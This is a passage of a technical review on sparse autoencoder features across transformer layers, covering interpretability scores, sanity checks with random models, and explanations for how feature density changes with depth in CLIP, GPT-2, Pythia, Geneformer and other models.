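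Explained variance is a better guide to density in this suite. It was highest at layer 2, which makes that layer the sparsest by this measure, but layer 2 was not the most monosemantic. This is weak evidence, because Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal call their analysis preliminary. Features that fire more often may also be easier to sort simply because they provide more good examples.

### From corners and colours to objects

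Kim, Kim and colleagues studied vision features at every depth in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs on three ViT-B models: CLIP, DINOv2 with registers, and an image classifier trained on labelled data. They examined 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories.

Early features mostly respond to simple patterns such as colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One first-layer feature fires on L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a patch. A feature at layer 5 fires on the foreheads of many different animals. The progression was similar in all three models.

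More abstract features are not necessarily easier to interpret. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues rated 640 features and neurons per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether each was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen people with no background in the field also gave ratings. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer, and generally found early and late layers easier to interpret than middle ones. Features in the middle layers often represented things that are hard to recognise, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point.

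The high ratings for early layers depend on what the raters see. An early feature may fire on a single patch, so raters can learn little about the feature from the whole image. Kim and colleagues therefore also showed them the most strongly activating patches. Researchers who showed only whole images could wrongly conclude that interpretability rises steadily with depth.

Kim and colleagues also measured density. They varied $k$ and the dictionary size at each layer, fitted a version of Gao and colleagues' error formula, and found the combinations that gave an FVU of 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary, except for the last two, which needed fewer. This partly matches the interpretability ratings, since the early layers are both sparser and easier to interpret. But density peaks just before the last two layers, whereas the ratings are lowest in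 the middle layers.

By contrast, in Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs for CLIP, the densest layers came fairly early. Kim and colleagues' result is probably more reliable because they trained many SAEs per layer, each for 50 passes through ImageNet. But they used a version of CLIP with smaller patches, and neither group corrected for a dominant direction.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the models use these features. Their residual replacement model is a network whose nodes are the features at each layer. It estimates how much a feature $u$ affects the output through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

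$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the target class minus its average score for all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. They first choose the final-layer features that matter most for the class, then work backwards, keeping at each layer the features most strongly linked to those already chosen.

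The chosen features accounted for 94% of the class score in the supervised model, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, averaged over different numbers of features. Randomly chosen features accounted for 27% to 30%, and neurons chosen by the same procedure accounted for 32% to 61%. The features therefore matter to the output, but these figures combine all layers, so they can't show a trend with depth.

### Suppressing features in CLIP

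If a feature has one clear meaning, removing it should change only the behaviour related to that meaning. Joseph and colleagues tested this at all twelve layers of CLIP. The first task was to identify gender in CelebA photographs without relying on blond hair. They found the SAE features that fired more strongly on blond people, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst. For the second task, they suppressed background features on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds.

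| Layer with suppressed features | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 24.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 22.7% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 22.4% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 22.7% |
| 11 | 80.6% | 22.4% |

The table supports Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that suppression works best in the middle layers only for CelebA, and only weakly. The exact CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably had 180 photographs. If so, suppression at layers 7 and 8 gained six correct answers and suppression at layer 11 gained five, which is too small a difference to establish which layer is best.

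For Waterbirds, layer 2 was best and layers 6 to 8 made no difference. Joseph and colleagues also tried a looser rule that let accuracy on other groups fall by up to four points. This gave much larger gains, and the best layers were 9 for CelebA and 5 for Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, and local ones such as hair in later layers. The results of both versions fit this idea, but two tasks are too few to test it properly.

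They also found that typically 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable, meaning that strongly activating one shifts CLIP's output towards a few concepts. Deeper layers affect the output more directly, so this doesn't show that their features are easier to interpret.

### SAEs with random parts

Interpretability scores are informative only if SAEs that have learned little score lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. At layer 12, this SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

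The constraint still leaves features room to change. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was also unconstrained.

Freezing a random encoder is a harder test, because automated scoring depends on when features fire. Only about 30% of the features in the SAE with the frozen encoder scored above 0.7. Automated scores can therefore detect a random encoder, but they barely distinguish a learned dictionary from one that stays close to random.

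Korznikov and colleagues ran two other tests at layers 12 and 19 of the model's 26. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a known concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. The table shows the results for SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Probing, layer 12 | Probing, layer 19 | Editing, layer 12 | Editing, layer 19 |
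|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

In all three rows, probing improves by 0.08 to 0.10 at the later layer, but causal editing gets worse. The probing gain is similar across rows, so it seems to come from the model's activations, where these concepts are easier to detect, rather than from better learned features. Causal editing may get worse because changes at layer 19 come too late to affect the answer.

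Korznikov and colleagues compared Joseph's CLIP SAEs at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with untrained SAEs by looking at images that activated rare features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had fairly clear meanings, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This resembles the dip that Kim and colleagues found in the middle layers, but the comparison was informal, and the trained features weren't always clearly better than the untrained ones.

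### Language models with random weights

Another control is to randomize the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 100 features per SAE with the fuzzing test.

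In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped across the layers tested. The gap was wider in smaller models, where the random versions scored relatively low. For comparison, replacing every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise lowered the scores to near chance.

A model with random weights can score well because it still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on a particular word, which is easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

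Reconstruction error also tended to fall with depth in both the trained and the random models. In a separate experiment, Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, and SAEs could then represent them more sparsely at the same explained variance. A fall in density with depth therefore need not result from training.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this as entropy:

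$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation over its strongest examples. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires only on one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and the features did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone is not enough to show that a feature is abstract, since entropy was also high when the input was noise. But a feature that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate description probably represents something more general than a word.

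### How far to trust the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores vary by chance. Five automated interpretability runs on the same Gemma Scope SAE gave an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, two single scores need to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is likely to be real. The scores of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained and near-random SAEs differ by 0.02, barely more than that.

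Each layer has its own SAE, trained separately, which adds another source of noise to comparisons between layers. Chanin trained four similar types of SAE three times each. On most metrics, including automated interpretability, the differences between runs and checkpoints were larger than the differences between types. Two other common metrics sometimes got worse as an SAE trained for longer.

Probing and causal editing are more useful for comparing Gemma layers 12 and 19. Chanin's thresholds for a reliable difference are 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.004 for causal editing. The differences between the layers are far larger, so they are unlikely to be measurement noise.

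For vision models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels that people had given to images, such as "striped belly" for a bird. They matched each label to as many as three features and measured how well those features predicted it. They then edited images to change one attribute at a time and calculated

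$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit changes solid bellies to striped ones. If the "striped" features go from firing on 20% of the images to 80%, and the "solid" features from 90% to 40%, the score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} = 0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$.

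Both the label-matching score and TAPAScore dropped sharply for untrained SAEs, but a widely used monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed. Gohil and colleagues had already found in *ViSAEBench* that more monosemantic features were not better for fine-grained classification. Ranking layers by monosemanticity alone is therefore not very informative.

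Klotz and colleagues studied image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and didn't compare layers, so their work helps with choosing a metric but doesn't show a trend with depth. They found that a moderate number of active features gave the best balance between matching labels and responding correctly to edits, so maximizing an SAE's sparsity doesn't maximize its interpretability.

### Which trends hold up

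The best-supported trend is that features become more abstract with depth. In language models, they become less tied to particular tokens, which does not happen in models with random weights. In vision transformers, they change from simple patterns to objects. People judged this change directly, and it appears in three models trained in different ways. Kim and colleagues did not test a vision transformer with random weights, but such a model is unlikely to have a feature for animal foreheads.

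The dip in interpretability in the middle layers of vision transformers is plausible but less certain. Two groups of people found it in blind ratings, but they had no untrained SAEs for comparison. There is no good evidence that features become steadily easier to interpret with depth, or that those in layer 20 of CLIP ViT-L are especially easy to interpret. The best layer for suppressing features in CLIP seems to depend on the task.

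## Why sparsity changes with depth

A typical token needs more features in some layers than in others. Features also become more abstract with depth, but that doesn't explain the difference in number. The literature suggests four explanations. Blocks may add features faster than they delete them. A model may work in stages, some of which need more features than others. Deeper layers may contain more kinds of feature than an SAE's dictionary has room for. The change may also come partly from how researchers measure it. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

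### A rise and fall in Pythia-160M

Any explanation has to cover the last layers as well as the early ones, but Bloom's table for GPT-2 small doesn't show clearly whether density falls at the end. Pythia-160M, another twelve-block language model, provides better evidence. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph et al., 2025) trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 entries on the residual stream after each block, using one sparsity penalty for the first eleven layers and a lighter one for the last. It also ran the SAEs on text with the words shuffled, because its main interest was how models respond to disordered input.

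| Blocks completed | L0 | Explained variance | Alive features | L0, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 92% | 100% | 30.2 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 81% | 100% | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 72% | 90% | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 81% | 80% | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 70% | 94% | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 71% | 22% | 14.9 |

The most useful comparisons are between layers with nearly the same explained variance. At 81%, the number of features needed rises about fivefold, from 13 at layer 3 to 68 at layer 9. At 70% to 72%, it is 32 at layers 6 and 11 and falls to 11, about a third as many, at layer 12, the last layer.

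Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction holds over 90% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-160M, so an SAE that reconstructed it well would explain at least that much. These SAEs explain less, so either the evaluation left out the tokens with massive activations or the SAEs reconstructed those tokens badly. If they reconstructed them badly, explained variance would be a poor measure of how well they reconstruct ordinary tokens, and the matches between layers would be weaker evidence.

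### Accumulation

Suppose each block adds $r$ active features to the stream and deletes a share $\delta$ of those already there. The number of active features then follows

$$n_{\ell+1} = (1-\delta)\,n_\ell + r.$$

If each block adds ten features and deletes a tenth of the old ones, the count rises from 12 to about 66 after nine blocks, much as it does in GPT-2 small, and then levels off towards $r/\delta = 100$. With constant rates, the count never falls, so accumulation can explain the rise, but the drop at the end of Pythia-160M requires the last blocks to behave differently.

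Adding more outputs to the residual stream is not enough to make it denser. If it were, untrained models would also become denser with depth, because their blocks write to the stream without having learned to delete anything. Heap and colleagues' random Pythia models instead tended to become easier to reconstruct with depth.

A more direct test follows individual features through the model. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK SAE on the vectors from all layers, so the same feature could be active at any layer. On any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, although that layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the model.

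They measured this by treating the layer number $L$ as a random variable, weighted by how active a feature $J$ is at each layer on a token $T$. Two ratios summarise the result:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L\mid J)]}.$$

The first ratio is large if a feature appears at many layers across the whole dataset, and it was between 54% and 88%. The second ratio is large if the feature also spans many layers on a single token, and it was only about 1% to 10%. In a twelve-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, ratios of 70% and 5% would give a variance of about 0.4 on one token, which is roughly the variance of a feature that stays on for two or three consecutive layers.

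This is strong evidence against features staying on, but it doesn't prove that blocks delete them. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled the vectors before encoding them. As later blocks write larger vectors, an old feature can remain in the stream at its original size and still drop out of the top 32. L0 also can't rise above 32 in this SAE, so L0 can't show directly whether the total number of features grows.

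Another possibility is that the features persist but their directions change between layers. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Features then spanned somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Features that disappear, merge or change direction

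Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared Bloom's SAEs for adjacent layers of GPT-2 small on ten million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or above with those of a feature in the next layer. One feature for the word "panic" was passed on from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features at each layer had no such counterpart in the next, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

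Some of this turnover must come from training a separate SAE for each layer, since only about half of the features recurred even when Delisle and Tan trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer. The 0.95 threshold is also strict enough that a general feature replaced by two more specific ones counts as having disappeared.

The missing features could also still be in the stream, in the part that the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked there and found no sign of them. They suggest instead that the features split or merged with others. For example, when a layer 2 feature for Estonia fires, two layer 1 features nearly always fire too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. If one new feature replaces two that fired together, L0 falls by one even though the model has kept the information. Merging could therefore lower density late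 in a model.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) separated inherited information from new information. They fitted a linear map plus a constant to predict a later layer's stream from an earlier layer's, then trained an SAE only on what the map did not predict. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the maps predicted a large share of the later layer's variance, though less when the layers were farther apart.

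In Pythia-1.4B, the unpredicted part of the stream was harder to reconstruct than the whole stream. With the same numbers of active features, SAEs explained 70% to 83% of the variance in the unpredicted part, compared with 82% to 90% for SAEs trained on the full stream. If features accumulate across layers, the unpredicted part should have been easier to reconstruct, because it no longer contains the inherited features. The comparison isn't decisive, because the map also removes any dominant direction that carries over between layers, which is easy to reconstruct, and leaves in any noise the blocks add.

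The dictionaries trained on the new part were less repetitive, with an average similarity between nearest directions of 0.19 instead of 0.22 at 80 active features. Poduval and colleagues think ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity to relearn what earlier layers already contained. This fits the high turnover, because a linear map can change the direction of every feature while preserving the information. Much of the stream's content seems to carry over, but its form keeps changing, so the number of features an SAE needs can rise or fall.

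### Stages of processing

Deng and colleagues' explanation for BERT was that a model first represents individual tokens, then computes many higher-level properties, and finally keeps those it needs for its output. If so, density should peak before the end of the model, and features should change from ones tied to single tokens, to abstract ones, to ones that affect the output.

The profile of Pythia-160M has this shape, apart from a dip after the first layer. The change in features also fits, since they become less tied to single tokens with depth, and some in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B act directly on the next token. Lawson and colleagues excluded the last layer from some comparisons because its vectors represent only the next-token prediction. But an exact prediction can still need many features, so narrowing down to the output doesn't guarantee a low L0.

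In Pythia-160M, shuffling single words raised L0 at layer 9 from 68 to 149 but barely changed it at layer 3. Shuffling blocks of 30 words raised L0 at layer 9 only to 71. Middle-layer density therefore depends on context, but it doesn't simply increase with how much sense the text makes. This complicates the explanation that middle layers are dense because they represent many abstract properties of a text, since destroying the text's meaning might be expected to leave them with less to represent.

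Suresh and colleagues think that the model activates more concepts as it tries to impose structure on disordered input. But the SAEs were trained on normal text, so they may instead need more features to approximate vectors unlike any in their training data. The feature counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers have also looked for stages without using SAEs, by measuring intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a small region of the data. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many dimensions the wire bends through.

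Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread locally in $d$ dimensions,

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d} \quad\text{for } x \geq 1.$$

The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions it is only 7% farther.

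"The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models" measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel, and ESM-2, which fills in missing parts of protein sequences. In the largest versions of both, intrinsic dimension peaked at about 32 early in the model and then fell. In ESM-2 it stayed between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers before rising again to about its input value. In iGPT it fell only to about 22, and the larger versions had a second, shallower peak. Information about image classes and protein families was clearest after the first peak, where dimension was low.

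*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar early peak in five language models with 32 layers each. The study used only the last token's vector from each 20-token passage, because only that token can draw on the whole passage. The peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, though in Meta's OPT it lasted from layer 17 to layer 23. Training created the peak, and it almost vanished on shuffled text.

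Several results suggest that the model's task changes around this peak. Passages with similar vectors at the peak generally did not have similar vectors at the first layer. Simple classifiers also identified grammatical and semantic properties much better from the peak onwards. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compared OPT's layers with recordings of human brain activity. Layers with higher intrinsic dimension tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85, and the layers after the peak shifted towards predicting the next token. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

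Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models first process meaning at the peak in dimensionality, whereas Valeriani and colleagues find the richest meaning in the low-dimensional layers after it. The difference could come from the data or the choice of vectors, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a sequence.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) measured prompt entropy, which is how varied the token vectors are within one prompt, and found a bottleneck in the middle layers of language and image models. This can coexist with a peak in intrinsic dimension, because intrinsic dimension compares vectors from different passages. Massive activations could produce such a bottleneck, because they make one direction dominate a prompt's vectors.

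### Why high dimension need not mean high L0

A layer can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high L0. Suppose 50 features are active on every token, and the strength of each is a different curved function of one quantity, such as the token's position in the text. Then L0 is 50, but the intrinsic dimension is 1, because that quantity determines the whole vector.

The estimated dimension can also be high when L0 is low. Suppose each token activates exactly one feature, so L0 is 1, and every token in the sample activates a different feature at the same strength. If the feature directions are perpendicular, all the vectors are equally far apart. Each vector's two nearest neighbours are then at the same distance, which makes the estimated dimension extremely high.

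Intrinsic dimension and L0 also diverge in real models. On shuffled text, intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers of larger language models, while L0 rises in Pythia-160M. Intrinsic dimension usually peaks between a fifth and two thirds of the way through a language model, while L0 peaks three quarters of the way through both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. These measurements come from models of different sizes, so the gap between the peaks is uncertain. The research on intrinsic dimension supports the idea of stages more than it supports a particular L0 profile.

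### Dictionary capacity

Third, later layers may contain more distinct features over the whole dataset. If the dictionary is too small to hold them all, the SAE has to combine several general entries where one specific entry would have been enough. L0 then rises even if the model itself uses no more features per token.

This explanation predicts that wider dictionaries help the dense layers most, which flattens the sparsity profile across depth. A smaller error alone would be weak evidence for it, because a wider dictionary would reduce the error in almost any layer.

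The main evidence for this explanation comes from GPT-2 small, where the share of alive features rises with depth. Pythia-160M shows the opposite, with almost no dead entries in the first three layers but about 20% dead at layer 9, where L0 peaks. Dead entries can result from poor training, so this doesn't rule out a shortage of useful entries, but L0 can peak even when the SAE doesn't use its whole dictionary.

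The most direct test used FlatASCEND, a small transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's medical record. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tried dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the residual stream at layer 6, the hardest layer to reconstruct on outpatient records. Widening the dictionary beyond four times the stream's width had very little effect on explained variance, while changing the number of active features mattered much more. Explained variance was already close to 100% at the input layer, so the profile across layers could flatten only if layer 6 improved.

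The vocabulary of medical codes is far smaller than GPT-2's, so a small dictionary may be enough for medical codes but not for text. In Zaher and colleagues' work on Gemma 2, the closest evidence for language models, depth alone did not predict which layers benefited most from wider dictionaries. It should have if dictionary capacity were the main reason density rises steadily with depth.

Lawson and colleagues also varied dictionary size. With 32 active features, wider dictionaries generally reduced the error, but at the last layer the largest ones increased it, which they attribute to dead features. A fair test of the capacity explanation therefore requires training each dictionary long enough to use its extra entries.

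### Measurement artefacts

Growing vectors and massive activations can both distort a depth profile, but they don't seem to produce all of it, since a rise and fall remained in the normalized SAEs for GPT-2 small.

How sparsity changes with depth also depends on the text. Pythia-160M's L0 is five times as high at layer 9 as at layer 3 on normal text, and eleven times as high on shuffled words with the same SAEs. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found a similar effect from typos in a small GPT-2 trained on error-free children's stories. When every word contained a typo, the number of different features active over a whole passage rose by nearly 30% at layer 6 of 8. A depth profile measured on clean prose may therefore not hold for chat logs or badly scanned documents.

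Weak sparsity penalties can hide how sparsity changes with depth. Suresh and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs on all twelve layers of CLIP, with penalties ranging from 0.0000000004 to 0.4. Explained variance was about 99% at every layer, and L0 stayed between 758 and 1,142 without a clear trend. Like *Prisma*'s counts, nearly all of these exceed the width of the residual stream, so they are little help in estimating how many features each layer needs.

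Results for Pythia also conflict. Heap and colleagues found that later layers tended to be easier to reconstruct in both trained and random models, which would mean those layers are sparser. This could be because the share of variance along the dominant direction changes, although that direction should matter less near the end of the model.

### Gene expression, proteins and medical records

Transformers trained on neither text nor images can show whether these profiles are specific to language. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Both models learned from about 30 million cells, each described by its gene activity. The SAE dictionaries were four times as wide as the residual stream, with 32 features active at a time. Sainsbury and colleagues tested FlatASCEND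 on outpatient and intensive-care records, using 16 active features. The table shows explained variance, with the layer number, counted from 0, in brackets. The FlatASCEND figures cover only layers 0, 3, 6 and 9.

| Model and data | First layer | Highest | Lowest | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 83.9% (0) | 85.3% (4) | 76.8% (17) | 76.8% (17) |
| scGPT | 92.0% (0) | 93.5% (4) | 85.7% (7) | 88.6% (11) |
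| FlatASCEND, outpatient | 100.0% (0) | 100.0% (0) | 84.8% (6) | 86.0% (9) |
| FlatASCEND, intensive care | 100.0% (0) | 100.0% (0) | 88.4% (9) | 88.4% (9) |

In all four rows, the early layers are easier to reconstruct than the later ones. The cause can't be that longer vectors weaken a sparsity penalty, because these are all TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. The pattern also can't be specific to language.

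The models differ in their later layers. Geneformer is hardest to reconstruct at its last layer, despite a small recovery around layers 10 and 11. Explained variance in scGPT is lowest at layer 7 and then recovers by about three points. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve for FlatASCEND, with its lowest point at layer 6 on both datasets. The four outpatient figures fit that description, but on intensive-care records explained variance falls further, from 89.5% at layer 6 to 88.4% at layer 9. The layer 9 vectors have passed through the model's final normalization, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

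Where there is a recovery, it begins about two thirds of the way through the model, close to where L0 peaks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But Geneformer becomes harder to reconstruct right up to the end, so the transformer architecture does not guarantee a late decline in density. The decline may depend on what the model has to produce. The protein model ESM-2 fits this idea, since it has to predict missing tokens and its intrinsic dimension returns near the end to about its value at the input. BERT has a similar task, and its last layers become sparser again, like its embeddings.

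Massive activations probably can't explain Geneformer's decline. In each layer, the top 50 directions by variance together account for at most 38% of it. Even if a single direction held that entire 38% at layer 4 and none at layer 17, content FVU would be about the same in both layers. If the difference were any smaller, layer 17 would be harder to reconstruct.

scGPT's profile is less certain. Its unexplained variance rises from 9.7% to 14.3% between layers 6 and 7. If a direction holding a third of the variance disappeared there, the unexplained share would rise by about this much without the rest of the stream becoming any harder to reconstruct.

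The features in these models also change quickly from layer to layer. In Geneformer, only 2% to 3% of features had a close match in direction at the next layer, and no feature from layer 0 lasted beyond layer 11. The caveat about separately trained SAEs applies here too, but such low figures are hard to reconcile with features accumulating unchanged.

FlatASCEND shows the clearest move from tokens to more general patterns. At layer 0, 46% of features fired on only one kind of medical event, and the average feature fired on three kinds. At layer 6, fewer than 1% fired on only one, and the average was 30. One layer 6 feature fired on three classes of drug that doctors use together to sedate intensive-care patients. Combinations like this fit the stages explanation, but they don't show why a layer that represents them should need more active features.

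### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Density rises and levels off, even without training | Fits the rise in GPT-2 small and most of Geneformer's profile, but not the fall in Pythia-160M or the results for untrained models. Features seldom stay active for long. |
| Stages | Density peaks between token-like early layers and output-focused late ones | Fits BERT, Pythia-160M and FlatASCEND on outpatient records. Geneformer shows no lasting recovery, and Qwen3-1.7B loses most performance in layers 2 to 4. |
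| Capacity | Wider dictionaries help the densest layers most | Alive features in GPT-2 small fit, but wider dictionaries barely helped FlatASCEND's hardest layer on outpatient records. |
| Measurement | The profile disappears after correction | Corrections can change the size of differences and the order of layers. The rise in GPT-2 small survives, and Geneformer's decline probably does too. |

The idea that models process their input in stages explains the most, particularly if later features combine or replace earlier ones instead of being added alongside them. But it is flexible enough to fit many profiles after the fact, and nobody has used it to predict where L0 will peak. A good test would be to train two otherwise identical models with different objectives. If the last stage depends on the output, the models' feature densities should differ most in the layers near the end.

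## Why image models and text models differ

CLIP's patches take more features to reconstruct than GPT-2's tokens. The gap is widest after the first few blocks, narrows later, and is much smaller for the CLS token. A good explanation should account for this pattern as well as the overall gap. *Prisma* (Joseph et al.) proposes four explanations: images carry more information, patches are large, tokens have different roles, and researchers designed SAE methods for text. The training objective and the geometry of visual features may also matter. The closest thing to a direct test comes from models that take in both images and text.

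### Information density

A GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 vocabulary items, so 16 bits are enough to identify it. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. It might show brown fur with a coarse texture, lit from the left, slightly blurred, in front of grass. If the model represents each of these properties separately, it needs more features for the patch than for a token.

This would also explain why the gap narrows with depth. After one block, GPT-2's vector depends mostly on the token and its position, and 15 features reconstruct it well. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, and L0 rises. An image patch has many properties from the start, so attention adds less to its vector.

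Counting pixels exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring patches are often alike. Fel and colleagues fitted a small set of landmark vectors to each image separately and rebuilt DINOv2's patch vectors as weighted averages of them. About ten landmarks per image did as well as their SAE with 32,000 dictionary entries. The patches of one image therefore differ in only a few ways. But this redundancy doesn't lower L0, because a feature that applies to the whole picture, such as blur, counts again on every patch.

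Joseph and colleagues add that images may lack the power law of language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found a similar pattern in how often features fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active feature, firing frequency fell roughly as $i^{-0.74}$ in the first SAE and $i^{-0.57}$ in the second, where $i$ is a feature's rank. If these slopes held across the whole dictionary, the most common tenth of features would account for 55% of all firings in the first SAE and 37% in the second, compared with 10% if all features were equally common.

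A limited dictionary captures more when feature frequencies follow a power law. In Michaud and colleagues' model, an SAE with $N$ entries does best by learning the $N$ most common features. If all features are equally common, leaving some out increases the loss more, and the SAE has to approximate the missing ones with combinations of others, which raises L0. Wider dictionaries should then help vision models more than language models.

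The flat distribution could also come from the dataset. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs in each of its 1,000 categories, whereas web text has no such balance. Training the same SAE on uncurated web images would show whether the power law is missing for images in general or only for ImageNet.

### Patch size

CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 50 tokens per image, and GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens of text, about 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues divide CLIP's L0 of 500 by 20 and get 25, which is in GPT-2's range. The total number of active features per input is also similar in the two models, but only if the text fills GPT-2's whole context.

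| Input | Tokens | L0 per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50 | 500 | 25,000 |
| Text filling GPT-2's context | 1,024 | 50 | 51,200 |
| Passage used for Bloom's SAEs | 128 | 50 | 6,400 |

Bloom's L0 figures come from passages only 128 tokens long. At that length, the divisor is 2.56 instead of 20, and CLIP's adjusted L0 is 195, about four times GPT-2's. An adjustment that depends so heavily on an arbitrary choice of passage length can't explain the gap. A longer passage has more features in total because it contains more text, but that total is a poor guide to how many features each token needs.

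*Prisma* makes a second adjustment, from 479 features per patch to 120. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but dividing the Kandinsky figure of 122,631 by 256 patches gives about 479, and dividing again by 4, the ratio of 1,024 to 256, gives about 120. The Kandinsky figure almost certainly counts alive features, so the result is not evidence about L0.

Patch size could still affect sparsity, because smaller patches each contain less of the image. Halving the patch width raises the number of patches from 49 to 196. If every feature belonged to a single place in the image, L0 per patch would then fall from 500 to 125.

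The real drop should be smaller, because many features describe more than one patch. Suppose 200 of the 500 features apply to the whole image and 300 are local. Quartering the local ones leaves 75, so each patch has 275 features, and the total across all patches more than doubles.

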